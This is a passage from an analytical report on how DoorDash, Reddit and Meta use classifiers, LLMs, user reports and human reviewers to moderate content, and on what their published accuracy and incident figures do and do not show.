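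Scores also make the system easier to change. If Dashers complain that DoorDash cancels too many orders, engineers can raise the threshold for cancelling without changing the one for blocking, which they couldn't do with stored yes-or-no answers. Pereira also argued that scores are more stable, because "is this message safe?" means different things to different people, whereas "how threatening is it?" is a narrower question, but offered no measurements to support this. Pereira advised keeping the scale simple, since an LLM that returns a five-digit score has not calculated anything that precise.

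Turning scores into actions can go wrong even when every score is right. In one example from the three-layer version in Pereira's 2025 post, a Dasher could cancel if a customer's message scored 4 or higher in at least two of the three categories. The threat above scores 5 in one category and 0 in the others, so this rule would not have let the Dasher cancel. In the 2026 version, a threat alone is enough.

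Because SafeChat's actions differ in severity, its mistakes do too. A wrongly censored word barely affects the sender, but a customer whose order is wrongly cancelled goes without dinner. A single precision figure would average over both kinds of mistake, so DoorDash would need a separate figure for each grade of action.

Human review comes after the automatic action. A Dasher can report the customer. According to *SafeChat*, a DoorDash help page for Dashers, the two will then not be matched again, and the safety team will review the conduct. The team can remove the customer from the platform. When DoorDash launched an earlier version of the tool in March 2024, it promised that this team would investigate every incident the tool identified. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, asked how many workers would do this and got no reply. By 2025, Pereira was describing human review as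 a step for severe or repeated offences.

### Calls and images

Calls need a different design because the other person hears a sentence before the software has transcribed and scored it. DoorDash can then only hang up, offer to cancel the order and prevent further contact. The same recall therefore prevents less abuse on calls than in chat. If SafeChat caught 90% of abusive messages and 90% of abusive calls, none of the caught messages would arrive, but the person abused in each caught call would still hear at least the beginning of the abuse.

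DoorDash introduced voice moderation in stages. At first, the model ran on all calls but took no action, and people reviewed the calls it flagged. The team adjusted the categories and thresholds until they trusted the results, and only then let the system end calls.

The team ran every image through an outside vision service for two weeks. Reviewers looked at the flagged images and at a sample of the unflagged ones, which could reveal harmful images that the model had missed. They found too many false positives, so DoorDash chose another model with finer categories, which adds about half a second per image. The 2025 post mentions no sample of unflagged calls, so the call trial could measure precision but not recall.

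### The abbreviation failure

At one point, SafeChat was delivering abusive messages written in abbreviations. Pereira gave no example, but "stfu" would fit. Such abbreviations probably appear many times in an LLM's training data, but the LLM never processed these messages because the small classifier at the front of the cascade had scored them as safe.

Testing the LLM alone would not have revealed the problem. If it had scored a thousand abbreviated insults correctly, engineers could have wrongly concluded that SafeChat could handle abbreviations.

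DoorDash learned of the gap from people. A Dasher who feels unsafe can contact chat support. Support staff can then pass the case to the safety team, according to DoorDash's *How do I report a serious health or safety emergency?* When human agents find that an abusive message got through, they tell the engineers, who work out which layer missed it. In this case, the engineers retrained the classifier after finding enough abusive messages with abbreviations to train on. The classifier was in its ninth version by June 2026.

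Complaints also showed that the LLM needed to score disrespect. SafeChat began with a fixed set of categories, listed in the 2025 post as profanity, threats and sexual content, but most of the complaints that reached a human were about disrespect. "Are you too stupid to read a map?" contains no profanity, threat or sexual content, so an LLM could correctly score it 0 on all three scales. The team added a fourth scale for disrespect.

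Adding a scale is easy because it only requires a change to the LLM's instructions. But the classifier also has to send disrespectful messages to the LLM, and if it learned from examples that didn't count disrespect as unsafe, it may clear many of them as safe. The new scale would then apply only to disrespectful messages that also look suspicious for some other reason. Pereira did not say whether the team retrained the classifier for the new category.

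Learning from complaints introduces a bias because people rarely complain about mild abuse. The team built its first training set from messages behind existing safety cases and ordinary harmless ones. The set had almost no messages of intermediate severity, so the classifier gave almost yes-or-no answers. The team then used the free moderation service to label such messages. The same bias presumably still affects which failures DoorDash hears about. If a kind of abuse upsets people but seldom leads to a complaint, the classifier can keep missing it in later versions.

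In *After It Works*, the abstract of another talk, Pereira says that DoorDash now also retrains the classifier on the LLM's judgements, so that the classifier can settle more cases alone and the company pays for fewer LLM calls. This carries the risk of circular bias that Kath and colleagues described, because the classifier learns the LLM's errors. It also can't fix a failure like the one with abbreviations if the LLM judges only the messages the classifier sends on, because the new training data would leave out the messages the classifier wrongly cleared.

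DoorDash could reduce this problem by having the LLM score a random 1% of the messages that the classifier clears. Nobody would be waiting for the result, so the delay wouldn't matter. This would add roughly 40,000 LLM calls a day, which is modest if the LLM already reads several hundred thousand messages a day but large if it reads only 8,000. Pereira mentioned some random analysis of the data but gave no details.

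### From SafeChat to a shared platform

Other teams at DoorDash soon asked for something similar to check profile pictures, names at signup and food reviews, and to look for fraud in chats and calls. DoorDash kept the trained classifier and the data but replaced the SafeChat software with a general moderation platform called Alchemy. SafeChat is now one chain of models and conditions on that platform. Each team sets up its own chain in a visual editor, without writing code, and decides what to do with the result.

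The platform can run a chain while the user waits, as it does for chat, or in the background. A background chain can use more steps and slower models because it doesn't have to finish within a fraction of a second, but it can't stop a message before delivery.

Before deploying a chain, a team can backtest it by running it on past cases. People mark each result as correct or incorrect, or as a true or false positive or negative, and the platform calculates the scores. The team can also test one step separately, which would help show whether a miss came from the classifier or the LLM.

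Pereira recommended about a thousand cases. DoorDash had tried larger sets, but the people labelling them got tired and "would just answer with anything", which made the scores worse. Some cases are hard to label even in a small set. A customer who writes "I'll pay you when you get here" may be attempting fraud, or may want to tip the Dasher extra for a favour.

A thousand cases can reveal a bad prompt, but they are too few to measure rare errors. If 0.2% of messages are abusive, a random thousand contains about two of them, so the team has to add abusive messages deliberately, which inflates the measured precision. If 500 of the thousand are harmless, a chain that wrongly blocks 0.6% of harmless messages would still have about a one in twenty chance of blocking none of them. At 4 million messages a day, that chain would wrongly block about 24,000.

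Past cases also include only what somebody noticed and saved. A test set built before the abbreviation complaints would probably have contained few abbreviations, so the faulty classifier could have passed. Alchemy can also run a new chain on live traffic without acting on the results, a method called shadow mode that DoorDash used for calls. Shadow mode covers current messages, but somebody still has to read a sample of the ones the chain would have let through.

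### When a model is down

SafeChat holds each message until a model has answered, so an outage could stop the chat. DoorDash sends its LLM requests through a gateway, shared software that can switch to another model when the first one fails. According to QCon AI (2026), the organiser of the Boston conference, DoorDash teams had previously written their own code for this, and some of it mishandled the providers' limits on request rates. The gateway can also repeat a request when an LLM returns an answer in the wrong format, and it returns an error after a set number of attempts.

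When DoorDash's own servers fail, SafeChat replaces its classifier with an outside moderation service until they recover. Pereira called this service slower but better than nothing. An LLM could be the backup on a platform with less traffic, but DoorDash's chat volume is too high.

A backup classifier can also overload the LLM if it passes on more messages than the usual classifier. Suppose the usual classifier sends 0.2% of messages to the LLM, as in the 2025 post, and the backup sends 10%, as the free service did in the first version. The LLM would receive 50 times as many messages, about 4.6 a second on average and more at dinner time. If the provider limits the request rate, switching to the backup could cause the LLM step to fail, even though the switch itself worked correctly. Leveson's chemical reactor failed in a similar way, with every part following its instructions. DoorDash has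 not reported such an incident. A team can check for this problem only by testing the backup and the LLM together.

Pereira did not explain what happens to a message if the backup fails too. DoorDash would have to either deliver it unchecked or hold it, and a Dasher standing outside a locked building may need that message to finish the delivery.

### The 50% fall in incidents

DoorDash found that the number of incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly 50% after it introduced SafeChat. Pereira presented this as a reduction in human harm rather than an improvement in model accuracy. This is the right kind of figure to look for because it covers the classifier, the LLM, the thresholds and the actions together, and a failure in any of them would raise the number of incidents.

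It is less clear which incidents the 50% covers. In the 2025 post, it refers to incidents of low and medium severity, but in the talk it refers to incidents driven by verbal abuse. If the post is more exact, the figure may exclude threats, which DoorDash treats as high severity. Pereira did not give the number of incidents or the dates of the two periods.

It is also unclear whether DoorDash adjusted the 50% reduction in incidents for growth. In March 2024 its tool was reviewing more than 1,400 messages a minute, or about 2 million a day, and by 2026 it was reviewing over 4 million a day. If the number of incidents halved while messages doubled, incidents per message fell by 75%, which is a larger improvement than the published figure. If the 50% already refers to incidents per message, it needs no adjustment.

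DoorDash didn't describe a control group of similar people who used the chat over the same period without SafeChat. In the year before March 2024, the company also introduced location sharing, safety check-ins and a quicker way to report incidents. Quicker reporting would tend to raise the incident count, and some of the other features might lower it.

A staggered launch can provide a control group. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (2025) describes how Activision introduced voice moderation in *Call of Duty* in North America in August 2023 and in the rest of the world, except the Asia-Pacific region, that November. If DoorDash had launched SafeChat in some cities before others, it could have used a method called difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in incidents in cities still waiting for SafeChat from the change in cities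 that had it. If incidents fell by 50% with SafeChat and by 20% without it, the system would account for 30 of the 50 points, provided that the two groups of cities would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Such a study can also find harm that doesn't show in an average. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) applied the method to the Great Ban, in which Reddit closed many communities because of hate and toxic speech. Toxicity fell only a little overall, and 5% of users became over 70% more toxic. Blocking one message is much milder than closing a community, but an angry customer whose message doesn't arrive can still phone the Dasher or wait at the door, and a count of verbal abuse in chat would miss some of that.

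Many incidents are missing from the count because drivers don't report them. Researchers at Georgetown University interviewed 41 delivery drivers in Washington, D.C., who worked for DoorDash and similar companies. About half had felt unsafe or feared for their physical safety on the job, and many of these had not reported an incident because they expected no help or feared a penalty for the disrupted order. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it outside busy restaurants. *Young women at risk* (Aguilar and Reynolds, 2026) describes similar pressures across app-based work, where customers can retaliate with bad reviews and platforms can deactivate workers. In the 2021 national survey it uses, 37% of app-based workers said that customers sometimes or often treated them rudely, and 19% said that they sometimes or often experienced unwanted sexual advances.

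These rates are higher than DoorDash's statement that more than 99.99% of deliveries involve no safety incident would suggest, partly because they are measured per Dasher rather than per delivery. A Dasher who makes 2,000 deliveries, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, has about an 18% chance of at least one. Rudeness also covers more than DoorDash would record as an incident. These differences don't explain the whole gap, and underreporting probably explains part of the rest.

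As with the fall in Whatnot's user reports, underreporting distorts the 50% only if people's willingness to report changed. SafeChat may have reduced it by letting Dashers leave an order with two taps and no effect on their ratings, since those who do so may not bother to file a report as well. Depending on how DoorDash counts these cases, its figures may no longer include some abuse that still happens in the chat. SafeChat's prompts could also have increased reporting, because they invite Dashers to report and promise that the customer won't find out who did.

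The incident count also doesn't measure wrongly blocked messages. A system that blocked every message would look perfect by this measure because it would end all abuse in the chat. DoorDash has published no false positive rate for text. If SafeChat wrongly blocked one harmless message in a thousand, it would block about 4,000 a day, including some with a gate code or an allergy warning. The recipients couldn't complain because they wouldn't know a message was missing.

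The senders might complain, but the SafeChat help page offers them no way to contest a block. A Dasher may also risk losing their account, since DoorDash's platform policy makes abusive or offensive language grounds for immediate deactivation. DoorDash's *Dasher Contract Violations FAQs* describes an appeal for Dashers deactivated for contract violations, but it doesn't mention blocked messages. DoorDash could estimate how often SafeChat blocks messages wrongly by having people read a random sample of 1,000 blocked messages, no more than it already recommends labelling for a single backtest.

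## Reddit: written rules, LLM judgement, user reports and volunteer moderators

DoorDash applies one policy to every chat on its platform, while Reddit's rules vary by community. Reddit is a forum site with over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). In a 2024 filing to the state of California, Reddit explained that its safety teams enforce one policy across the whole site, while moderators write and enforce extra rules for their own communities. For example, a joke that breaks the rules of a grief support group may be normal in a group for football fans. The moderators are unpaid volunteers.

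### One comment before the LLM

A subreddit for home bakers might have the rule "no personal attacks". Its moderators can't read every comment, so they use AutoModerator, a rule engine that Reddit provides to its communities. One of their AutoModerator rules might hide any comment that contains "idiot", "moron" or "stupid" and put it in the moderators' queue.

A baker writes "I'm such an idiot, I forgot the salt", and AutoModerator hides the comment, although it attacks nobody. Someone else replies to a photograph of a flat loaf with "Maybe stick to toast", and that comment stays up because it contains none of the three words. The moderators could add "stick to toast" to the list, but the next insult will probably use other words.

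AutoModerator can also check operational flags, such as an account's age or karma, a score based on other users' votes. In an announcement that Social Media Today quotes, Reddit called age and karma thresholds "invisible barriers" for new users and said it wanted communities to rely on them less. But the thresholds slow down banned users who return with new accounts.

*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes moderators' complete control over AutoModerator as the tool's key advantage. The paper cites a study by Jhaver and colleagues, who interviewed 16 moderators and found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but could also create unnecessary work. Somebody has to maintain the rules, and whoever wrote them may have left the subreddit years ago, as Horne (2026) points out in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*.

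The same is true of the bots that some communities run alongside AutoModerator. Reddit plans to end the public access that many bots depend on by March 2027, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. Reddit asked moderators to get in touch if they don't know who maintains a bot their community relies on.

When AutoModerator misses a comment, readers can downvote it, which makes it less visible, or report it, which puts it in the moderators' queue. A moderator then removes the comment or leaves it up.

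### How much user reports catch

Reddit moderators remove only about one in ten antisocial comments, according to a study by Park and colleagues cited in *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024). Bajpai and Chandrasekharan take this as a sign that handling reports may be a major bottleneck. They also cite an estimate that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020.

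The one-in-ten figure has other possible explanations. Suppose moderators find bad comments only through reports. The figure would be the same whether readers report half of them and moderators remove a fifth of those, or readers report an eighth and moderators remove four-fifths. A better queue could help a lot if moderators are leaving up most of the reported comments, but hardly at all if readers rarely report. Some of the comments may also have been antisocial without breaking their community's rules.

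Bajpai and Chandrasekharan simulated the moderation queue because observing moderators at work would have required tracking software that many volunteers might refuse. They found that simple changes to the queue's features could improve it. Their simulation starts with a fixed set of reports and adds no new ones, so it can compare ways of working through a backlog but can't show how far moderators would fall behind in a real queue.

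Evidence from other services suggests that many people don't report problems. Only about 3% of Bluesky's users reported anything in a year, and many of the delivery drivers in the Georgetown interviews kept quiet about incidents. However, this doesn't necessarily mean that most harmful posts go unreported, because one report is enough to alert a moderator.

Suppose one reader in 200 would report "Maybe stick to toast", and readers decide independently. If 1,000 people read the comment, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. If only 20 people read it, the chance is less than 10%. Reports should therefore work fairly well for comments on popular posts and badly for replies deep in a quiet thread, even though the baker who posted the photograph will probably see the comment in either place.

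The same numbers help explain the delay. On average, the first report would come from the 200th reader. A busy thread may reach that many readers in a few minutes, but a quiet one may never do so. After a report, a moderator still has to open the queue.

Reports also depend on readers recognising harm and objecting to it. In a community whose members enjoy insulting outsiders, hardly anyone will report an insult. Each comment in a coordinated campaign to praise a product may look sincere, so readers have nothing obvious to report. Reddit now uses LLMs to look for such patterns across the site.

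Some people may stop flagging content because the results disappoint them. In *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), participants often found the outcome of flagging disappointing but still considered flags vital, partly because they could complain anonymously. Some had tried commenting publicly or messaging the poster instead, and got inappropriate replies or none. The study covered people who flag, so it can't be used to estimate how many people never do.

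### False reports

Some people use reports to harass others. When a user reports that someone may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, Reddit sends that person a message with sources of help. People have abused this feature to spam other users. False reports also fill the moderators' queue.

In September 2026, Reddit began blocking self-harm reports that it judges to be abusive, according to Releasebot. It sends no message to the reported person, keeps the report out of the moderators' queue and warns the reporter, who can appeal. This filter runs before the moderators' review, so, as in any cascade, they never see a sincere report that it blocks by mistake. A person in danger then gets no message, and a worried friend who gets a warning may hesitate to report again. The announcement gave no error rate.

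Groups can do more damage when a set number of reports triggers an automatic action. Suppose the baking subreddit has AutoModerator hide any comment with five reports. Five people who dislike a baker can then hide any of that baker's comments within minutes. But if one reader in 200 reports a real insult, about 1,000 people will read it before it is hidden. Lowering the limit to two would hide insults sooner, but it would also let two people hide anyone's comments.

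Moderators can reduce this risk by keeping reported comments visible while they are in the queue. False reports then take up moderators' time but can't remove a comment on their own. In the European Union, platforms also have legal duties when handling notices from users.

It isn't clear how common coordinated false reporting is on Reddit. The company said in July 2026 that it was cancelling nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, which shows that many people or bots try to manipulate its user signals, but it gave no similar figure for false reports.

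### Enforcement across the whole site

Reddit's safety teams use automated tools and human review to enforce the site-wide policy. In a July 2026 post that Releasebot reproduces, Reddit said it had extended automated enforcement against hate and violence to all English text on the site. It reported that enforcement actions had risen by more than 200%, while false positives and users' exposure to potentially harmful content had each fallen by more than 40%.

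The figure for false positives could refer to the number of wrong removals or to the share of removals that are wrong. Suppose Reddit used to remove 1,000 posts a day for hate or violence, 100 of them wrongly, and now removes 3,000. A 40% fall in the number would mean 60 wrong removals a day, while a 40% fall in the share, from 10% to 6%, would mean 180. Reddit listed the figure under "Higher Precision", which suggests that it refers to the share. If so, the system may wrongly remove more posts than before, even though a smaller share of its removals are wrong.

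Reddit also said that the average time between detection and enforcement was under five seconds, down from hours. This figure excludes the time a post is up before the system detects it, so a threat could stay up for three days and still be recorded as taking less than five seconds.

Even a correct and fast decision by a filter can also come too late to stop a notification. Some communities use Reddit's filters for harassment or mature content. Reddit used to send reply notifications without waiting for these filters, so an insult could reach someone's phone even if the filter then removed it from the page. In September 2026, Reddit announced that it had begun delaying reply notifications in those communities by a few seconds.

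### Rules Hub

In August 2026, Reddit announced a wider test of Rules Hub, in which an LLM judges whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a community's rule. Horne reports that Reddit had already tested the tool for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities. In the baking subreddit, the LLM could let through "I'm such an idiot, I forgot the salt" and catch "Maybe stick to toast". The toast comment might be a joke between old friends, and whether the LLM can recognise that depends on how much of their history it receives.

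Moderators choose which rules to enforce automatically and what happens to a suspected violation. The options are "send to queue, filter, or remove", according to the announcement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Old Reddit a threat to AI data scraping, says platform*. On Reddit, filtering usually means hiding content until a moderator reviews it.

This choice can matter as much as the LLM's accuracy. Suppose the bakers write 1,000 comments a day, 20 of which are personal attacks, and the LLM has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 18 attacks and about 20 harmless comments. If the moderators send these to the queue and leave them visible, they have about 38 comments to read, and people can see the attacks until a moderator removes them. If they filter them, about 20 harmless comments stay hidden until a moderator approves them. If they remove them automatically, nobody has to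 review them, but the subreddit loses about 20 harmless comments a day unless somebody checks the logs or an author complains.

Authors can't complain about a removal they don't notice. In October 2026 Reddit began testing automatic notices to people when a moderator removes their post by hand, but the test excludes comments and anything AutoModerator removes.

Moderators can test a Rules Hub rule on older posts before turning it on, and can read logs of why it acted. Both features are useful, but moderators' past decisions are a poor standard for judging whether a rule works. *Watch Your Language* (2023) describes a test of GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, on comments from the subreddit r/worldnews. Two people reviewed 244 comments on which the model and the subreddit's moderators had disagreed. The reviewers agreed with the model on 48% of the comments that it flagged and the moderators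 left up, and on 16% of those that it did not flag and the moderators removed. One comment that the model flagged and the moderators left up was a plain insult containing the word "idiot", which even the bakers' AutoModerator rule would have caught.

If moderators remove only one in ten antisocial comments, a good LLM will seem to produce many false positives when they test it against their past decisions. They should read the disagreements before concluding that the LLM is wrong. But volunteers quickly lose patience with real false positives. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* describes a trial in which a model reported comments it classified as toxic on one subreddit. The moderators asked the researchers to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

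Reddit's announcements include no accuracy figures for Rules Hub. Reddit first offered it to newly created communities, then in September added communities that had no AutoModerator rules and moderators who had recently signed up for early access. This rollout is cautious, and Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. But good results in new communities would be weak evidence that it works in communities with many years of AutoModerator rules.

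Some moderators are sceptical. *Reddit mods*, a second-hand account by Scott, quotes one who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice president of community reportedly conceded that the tool was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said that was still the goal. One moderator's complaint can't show how common the problem is, and Reddit has since extended Rules Hub to some rules it couldn't support before. Still, accuracy scores can hide this kind of limit. If the LLM can't enforce six of the eight rules, its recall for violations of those six is zero.

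Reddit plans for Rules Hub and two related tools to eventually replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions. According to The Next Web, Reddit has promised not to change existing workflows until it has tested the replacements with moderators and shown that they work. Yang found that rules and an LLM have few misses in common, which is a reason to keep some fixed rules even after the replacement, though the finding may not hold for insults between bakers. A subreddit could keep AutoModerator for things like banned links, much like the hard-rule override in Temporal's recipe, and use the LLM for rules about tone.

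### Who interprets the rule

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, object to relying on this kind of moderation, which they call "policy-as-prompt". Someone writes the policy in ordinary language and gives it to a general-purpose LLM as an instruction, so changing the policy seems as easy as editing a sentence.

Their technical objection is that the sentence doesn't fully control the model. An LLM gives priority to instructions from the company that built it, then to those from the business using it, then to those from the user. A community's rule may therefore conflict with instructions that its moderators didn't write and may not be able to read. For example, a subreddit for horror writers might allow detailed descriptions of murder, while a higher-priority instruction requires the model to treat graphic violence as harmful.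 Users can also hide instructions to the model in their posts.

Their other objection is about how communities govern themselves, and it would hold even if models followed every instruction perfectly. When volunteers apply a rule, they use what they know about the community, argue over hard cases and sometimes change the rule as a result. Neumann and colleagues argue that the community loses that expertise if an LLM does this work. Moderators may start wording rules so that the model can apply them, or keep the instructions secret so that people can't get around them. An LLM also can't take responsibility for a removal, so the researchers want LLMs only to assist or supplement human decisions.

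The paper is a short argument that draws on earlier research, and it doesn't test Rules Hub or any other moderation system. The worry about lost expertise is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how large the effect would be.

Moderators still control Rules Hub, since they write the rules, choose the action and can turn it off. Fixed patterns also lead to mistakes about intent, as in the case of the baker who forgot the salt. AutoModerator, too, removes posts without a person approving the removal first. Human moderators aren't a perfect standard either, judging by the r/worldnews comments. Without an LLM, a small team with a long queue may leave posts unreviewed.

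This reply is convincing when moderators send suspected violations to the queue, because a person then decides on each removal. It is weaker for automatic removal. An AutoModerator rule is crude, but a moderator can read it and predict what it will catch, and it changes only when a moderator edits it. An LLM may apply the same written rule differently after Reddit updates the model. When Reddit improved the model in September, it warned that some rules that had been off might become active, and promised to contact the affected communities first.

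Moderators can also choose an action for a rule without agreeing on what the rule means. The baking community may never have decided whether "Maybe stick to toast" is a personal attack. Two moderators who see the comment in their queue can disagree about it and perhaps rewrite the rule, but if Rules Hub removes it automatically, they will discuss it only if someone opens the log.

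## Meta: replacing human reviewers with LLMs

Reddit's volunteer moderators choose whether an LLM removes a post or only sends it to their queue, but Meta makes that choice for everyone on Facebook and Instagram. In 2026, Meta began moving much of its reviewers' work to LLMs. Whatnot, DoorDash and Reddit each added an LLM to their existing layers, while Meta is replacing a layer, human review, so its users lose whatever the reviewers caught or corrected that the LLM does not.

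### From March to November 2026

Meta had been preparing the change for about a year. In a May 2025 report quoted by the radio station WYSU (2025), Meta wrote that LLMs were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas". That December, Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that an LLM had detected accounts that impersonate celebrities better than both the company's automated systems and its reviewers.

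On 19 March 2026, Meta publicly announced that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and would rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Meta said each system would first have to perform consistently better than the current methods. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools use LLMs, but it quoted this condition as if Meta had already met it.

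By June the rollout had sped up. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the Financial Times reported that LLMs had taken over about half of all requests for human review and that Meta planned to raise this above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources expected savings of billions of dollars a year, but Meta denied that cost was the motive.

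The 90% in the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, is a share of review requests, not of staff. Half of the human reviews is much less than half of all moderation decisions, because Meta's older automated systems already settled many cases without a person.

Meta was shrinking as a whole during these months. It laid off 10% of its employees in May and moved 7,000 others to AI projects, according to Сизов (2026), in *Цукерберг каже, що Meta припустилася «помилок» у зміні робочої сили*, a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. In a June memo, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg admitted mistakes and said Meta had let teams shrink knowing it could move some people back if it had misjudged. That may work for employees still at the company, but it is much harder with contractors, who were the first to lose work because Meta did not renew their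 firms' contracts. According to Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, Reuters later found that Meta's leaders had planned to cut team sizes by 60%, though not specifically in moderation, before Zuckerberg changed course.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds, and that the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and quickly removed legitimate posts (bdnews24, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports that one employee had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams and discovered that they no longer existed.

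### One post before and after

Suppose a journalist in Nairobi posts a video of a politician threatening a crowd and captions it in Swahili, "Listen to the kind of peace they promise us." The caption is bitterly sarcastic and the post reports news, but the video does contain a threat.

Under the old arrangement, a classifier might flag the post or a reader might report it. It could then go to one of the thousands of contractors who, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*, reviewed such content around the world. A reviewer who spoke Swahili and followed Kenyan politics would probably recognise the sarcasm. A reviewer without that knowledge, or with ten seconds to decide, might remove the post, and the journalist could then appeal to another person.

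An LLM may now decide instead of a human reviewer. It may well do better than the old classifiers, which had trouble with satire and with changes in everyday language. Meta trained its LLMs partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Appeals are good training examples because each case was reviewed twice. But like the complaints that DoorDash learns from, they leave out the mistakes that nobody contested. As people decide fewer cases, Meta will also have fewer new examples for correcting the model.

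| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged or reported posts and ads | Automated systems and human reviewers | LLMs handle about half of the requests that went to people, with over 90% planned for some types of content |
| Deciding an appeal against the removal of a post | Human reviewers | Users can still appeal, but Meta has not promised that a person will decide |
| Deciding a final appeal against a disabled account | People | People |
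| Reporting a user to the police | People | People |
| Writing the rules and testing the models | People | People |

Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to keep people in charge of the last three tasks and to strengthen its specialist team. A person should therefore make the final decision on the appeal if the journalist loses the whole account, but the journalist has no such assurance if Meta removes only the video.

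Meta also said that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The two figures are hard to compare because one counts people and the other counts languages, and the 80 languages probably covered most people online already. Coverage also doesn't measure how accurate the model is in each language, since an LLM can return a verdict on a Swahili caption whether or not it interprets the joke correctly.

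### What the 13% and the 10% measure

Meta's main evidence is that, on average, the LLMs in its tests made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing the rules and found 10% more violations. Meta gave these figures to the Guardian, Harrison Dupré's source, in November as the result of its "latest tests", but The Decoder had reported the same figures in June. They probably come from tests in the spring, so we can learn little from them about how the LLMs performed as Meta gave them more work.

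It is also unclear which model they describe. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, but shortly before the June report it told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Muse Spark may make different mistakes from Gemini, so the tests would need repeating.

To count mistakes, Meta needs a correct answer for each post. Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers define the correct answer, the LLM can't outscore them, and the "humans" it beat must be the ordinary reviewers. Meta has not explained how it determines the correct answer or which reviewers the LLM beat.

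The correct answers can also change. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta reported that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram, meaning the estimated share of views that go to such content, had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. It attributed the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples. The measured prevalence rose by about half, a much larger difference than the 13% between people and LLMs.

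Like Reddit's false positives, Meta's "mistakes" could mean either the number of wrongful removals or the share of removals that are wrong. If "mistakes" also includes harmful posts left up, the 13% and 10% figures partly measure the same gain.

Even a clear improvement in these figures wouldn't show what Meta loses by removing the reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch 900 violations and an LLM catches 10% more, or 990. Those 990 might include only 810 of the reviewers' 900, plus 180 that the reviewers missed. Using both would catch 1,080 violations, while replacing the reviewers would miss 90 that they had caught. Meta has published evidence only about the violations that reviewers miss. It said that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but it did not say how many violations the review teams catch and the LLMs miss.

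Some of the early results are far better than the average. For adult sexual solicitation, Meta's system caught twice as much as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If solicitation made up a tenth of all violations, catching twice as much of it would raise the total caught by 10%, leaving no net gain across the other areas. This suggests that the gains are uneven, but it doesn't prove that LLMs do worse than people anywhere, because the tests may have covered different mixes of content. Meta would have to publish results for each policy area to show where, if anywhere, people still do better.

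### More decisions, more mistakes

An LLM can read far more posts than Meta could pay people to read, and Meta lists the ability to add capacity in any language as an advantage. Because more posts are reviewed, the total number of errors can rise even if the error rate falls.

With invented numbers, suppose reviewers make 1,000,000 decisions and get 5% of them wrong, which is 50,000 mistakes. The LLM makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision, so its error rate is 4.35%. If Meta also has it make 20% more decisions, it gets 52,200 of 1,200,000 wrong. In general terms,

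0.87 × 1.20 = 1.044,

or about 4% more mistakes. The break-even point is 15% more decisions. The additional 200,000 decisions would presumably also catch harmful posts that nobody had checked before, so 2,200 more mistakes might be a reasonable price. But Meta couldn't then tell users that they face fewer mistakes than before.

Meta acknowledges in *False Positive Volume* (2025) that acting on more content at the same precision results in more wrongful removals.

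Enforcement mistakes can also fall because a company removes less content, even if its judgement has not improved. Meta claimed in 2025 that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by roughly 50% in one quarter, without explaining how it calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Over the same period, spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. A company that removes half as much at the same precision will make half as many wrongful removals.

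Better evidence for Meta comes from precision, the share of its live removals that were correct. Meta estimates this by having people label samples of the content it has acted on, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties, according to *Precision* (2025). In the third quarter of 2025, precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Wrongful removals on Instagram therefore went from up to 13% of all removals to about 8% while LLMs took over a large part of the reviewing. The older automated systems and the remaining reviewers also contributed to these figures, so the LLMs' share of the improvement is unknown. Still, overall precision would probably have fallen if the LLMs had removed harmless posts on a massive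 scale.

### What an average hides

A problem in one policy area can have little effect on overall precision. Each quarter, Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million pieces of content for violence with 70% precision. Overall precision is 94.4%. If precision for violence then drops to 50%, wrongful removals in that area, such as that of the journalist's video, rise from 2.4 million to 4 million, but overall precision only falls to 93.8%.

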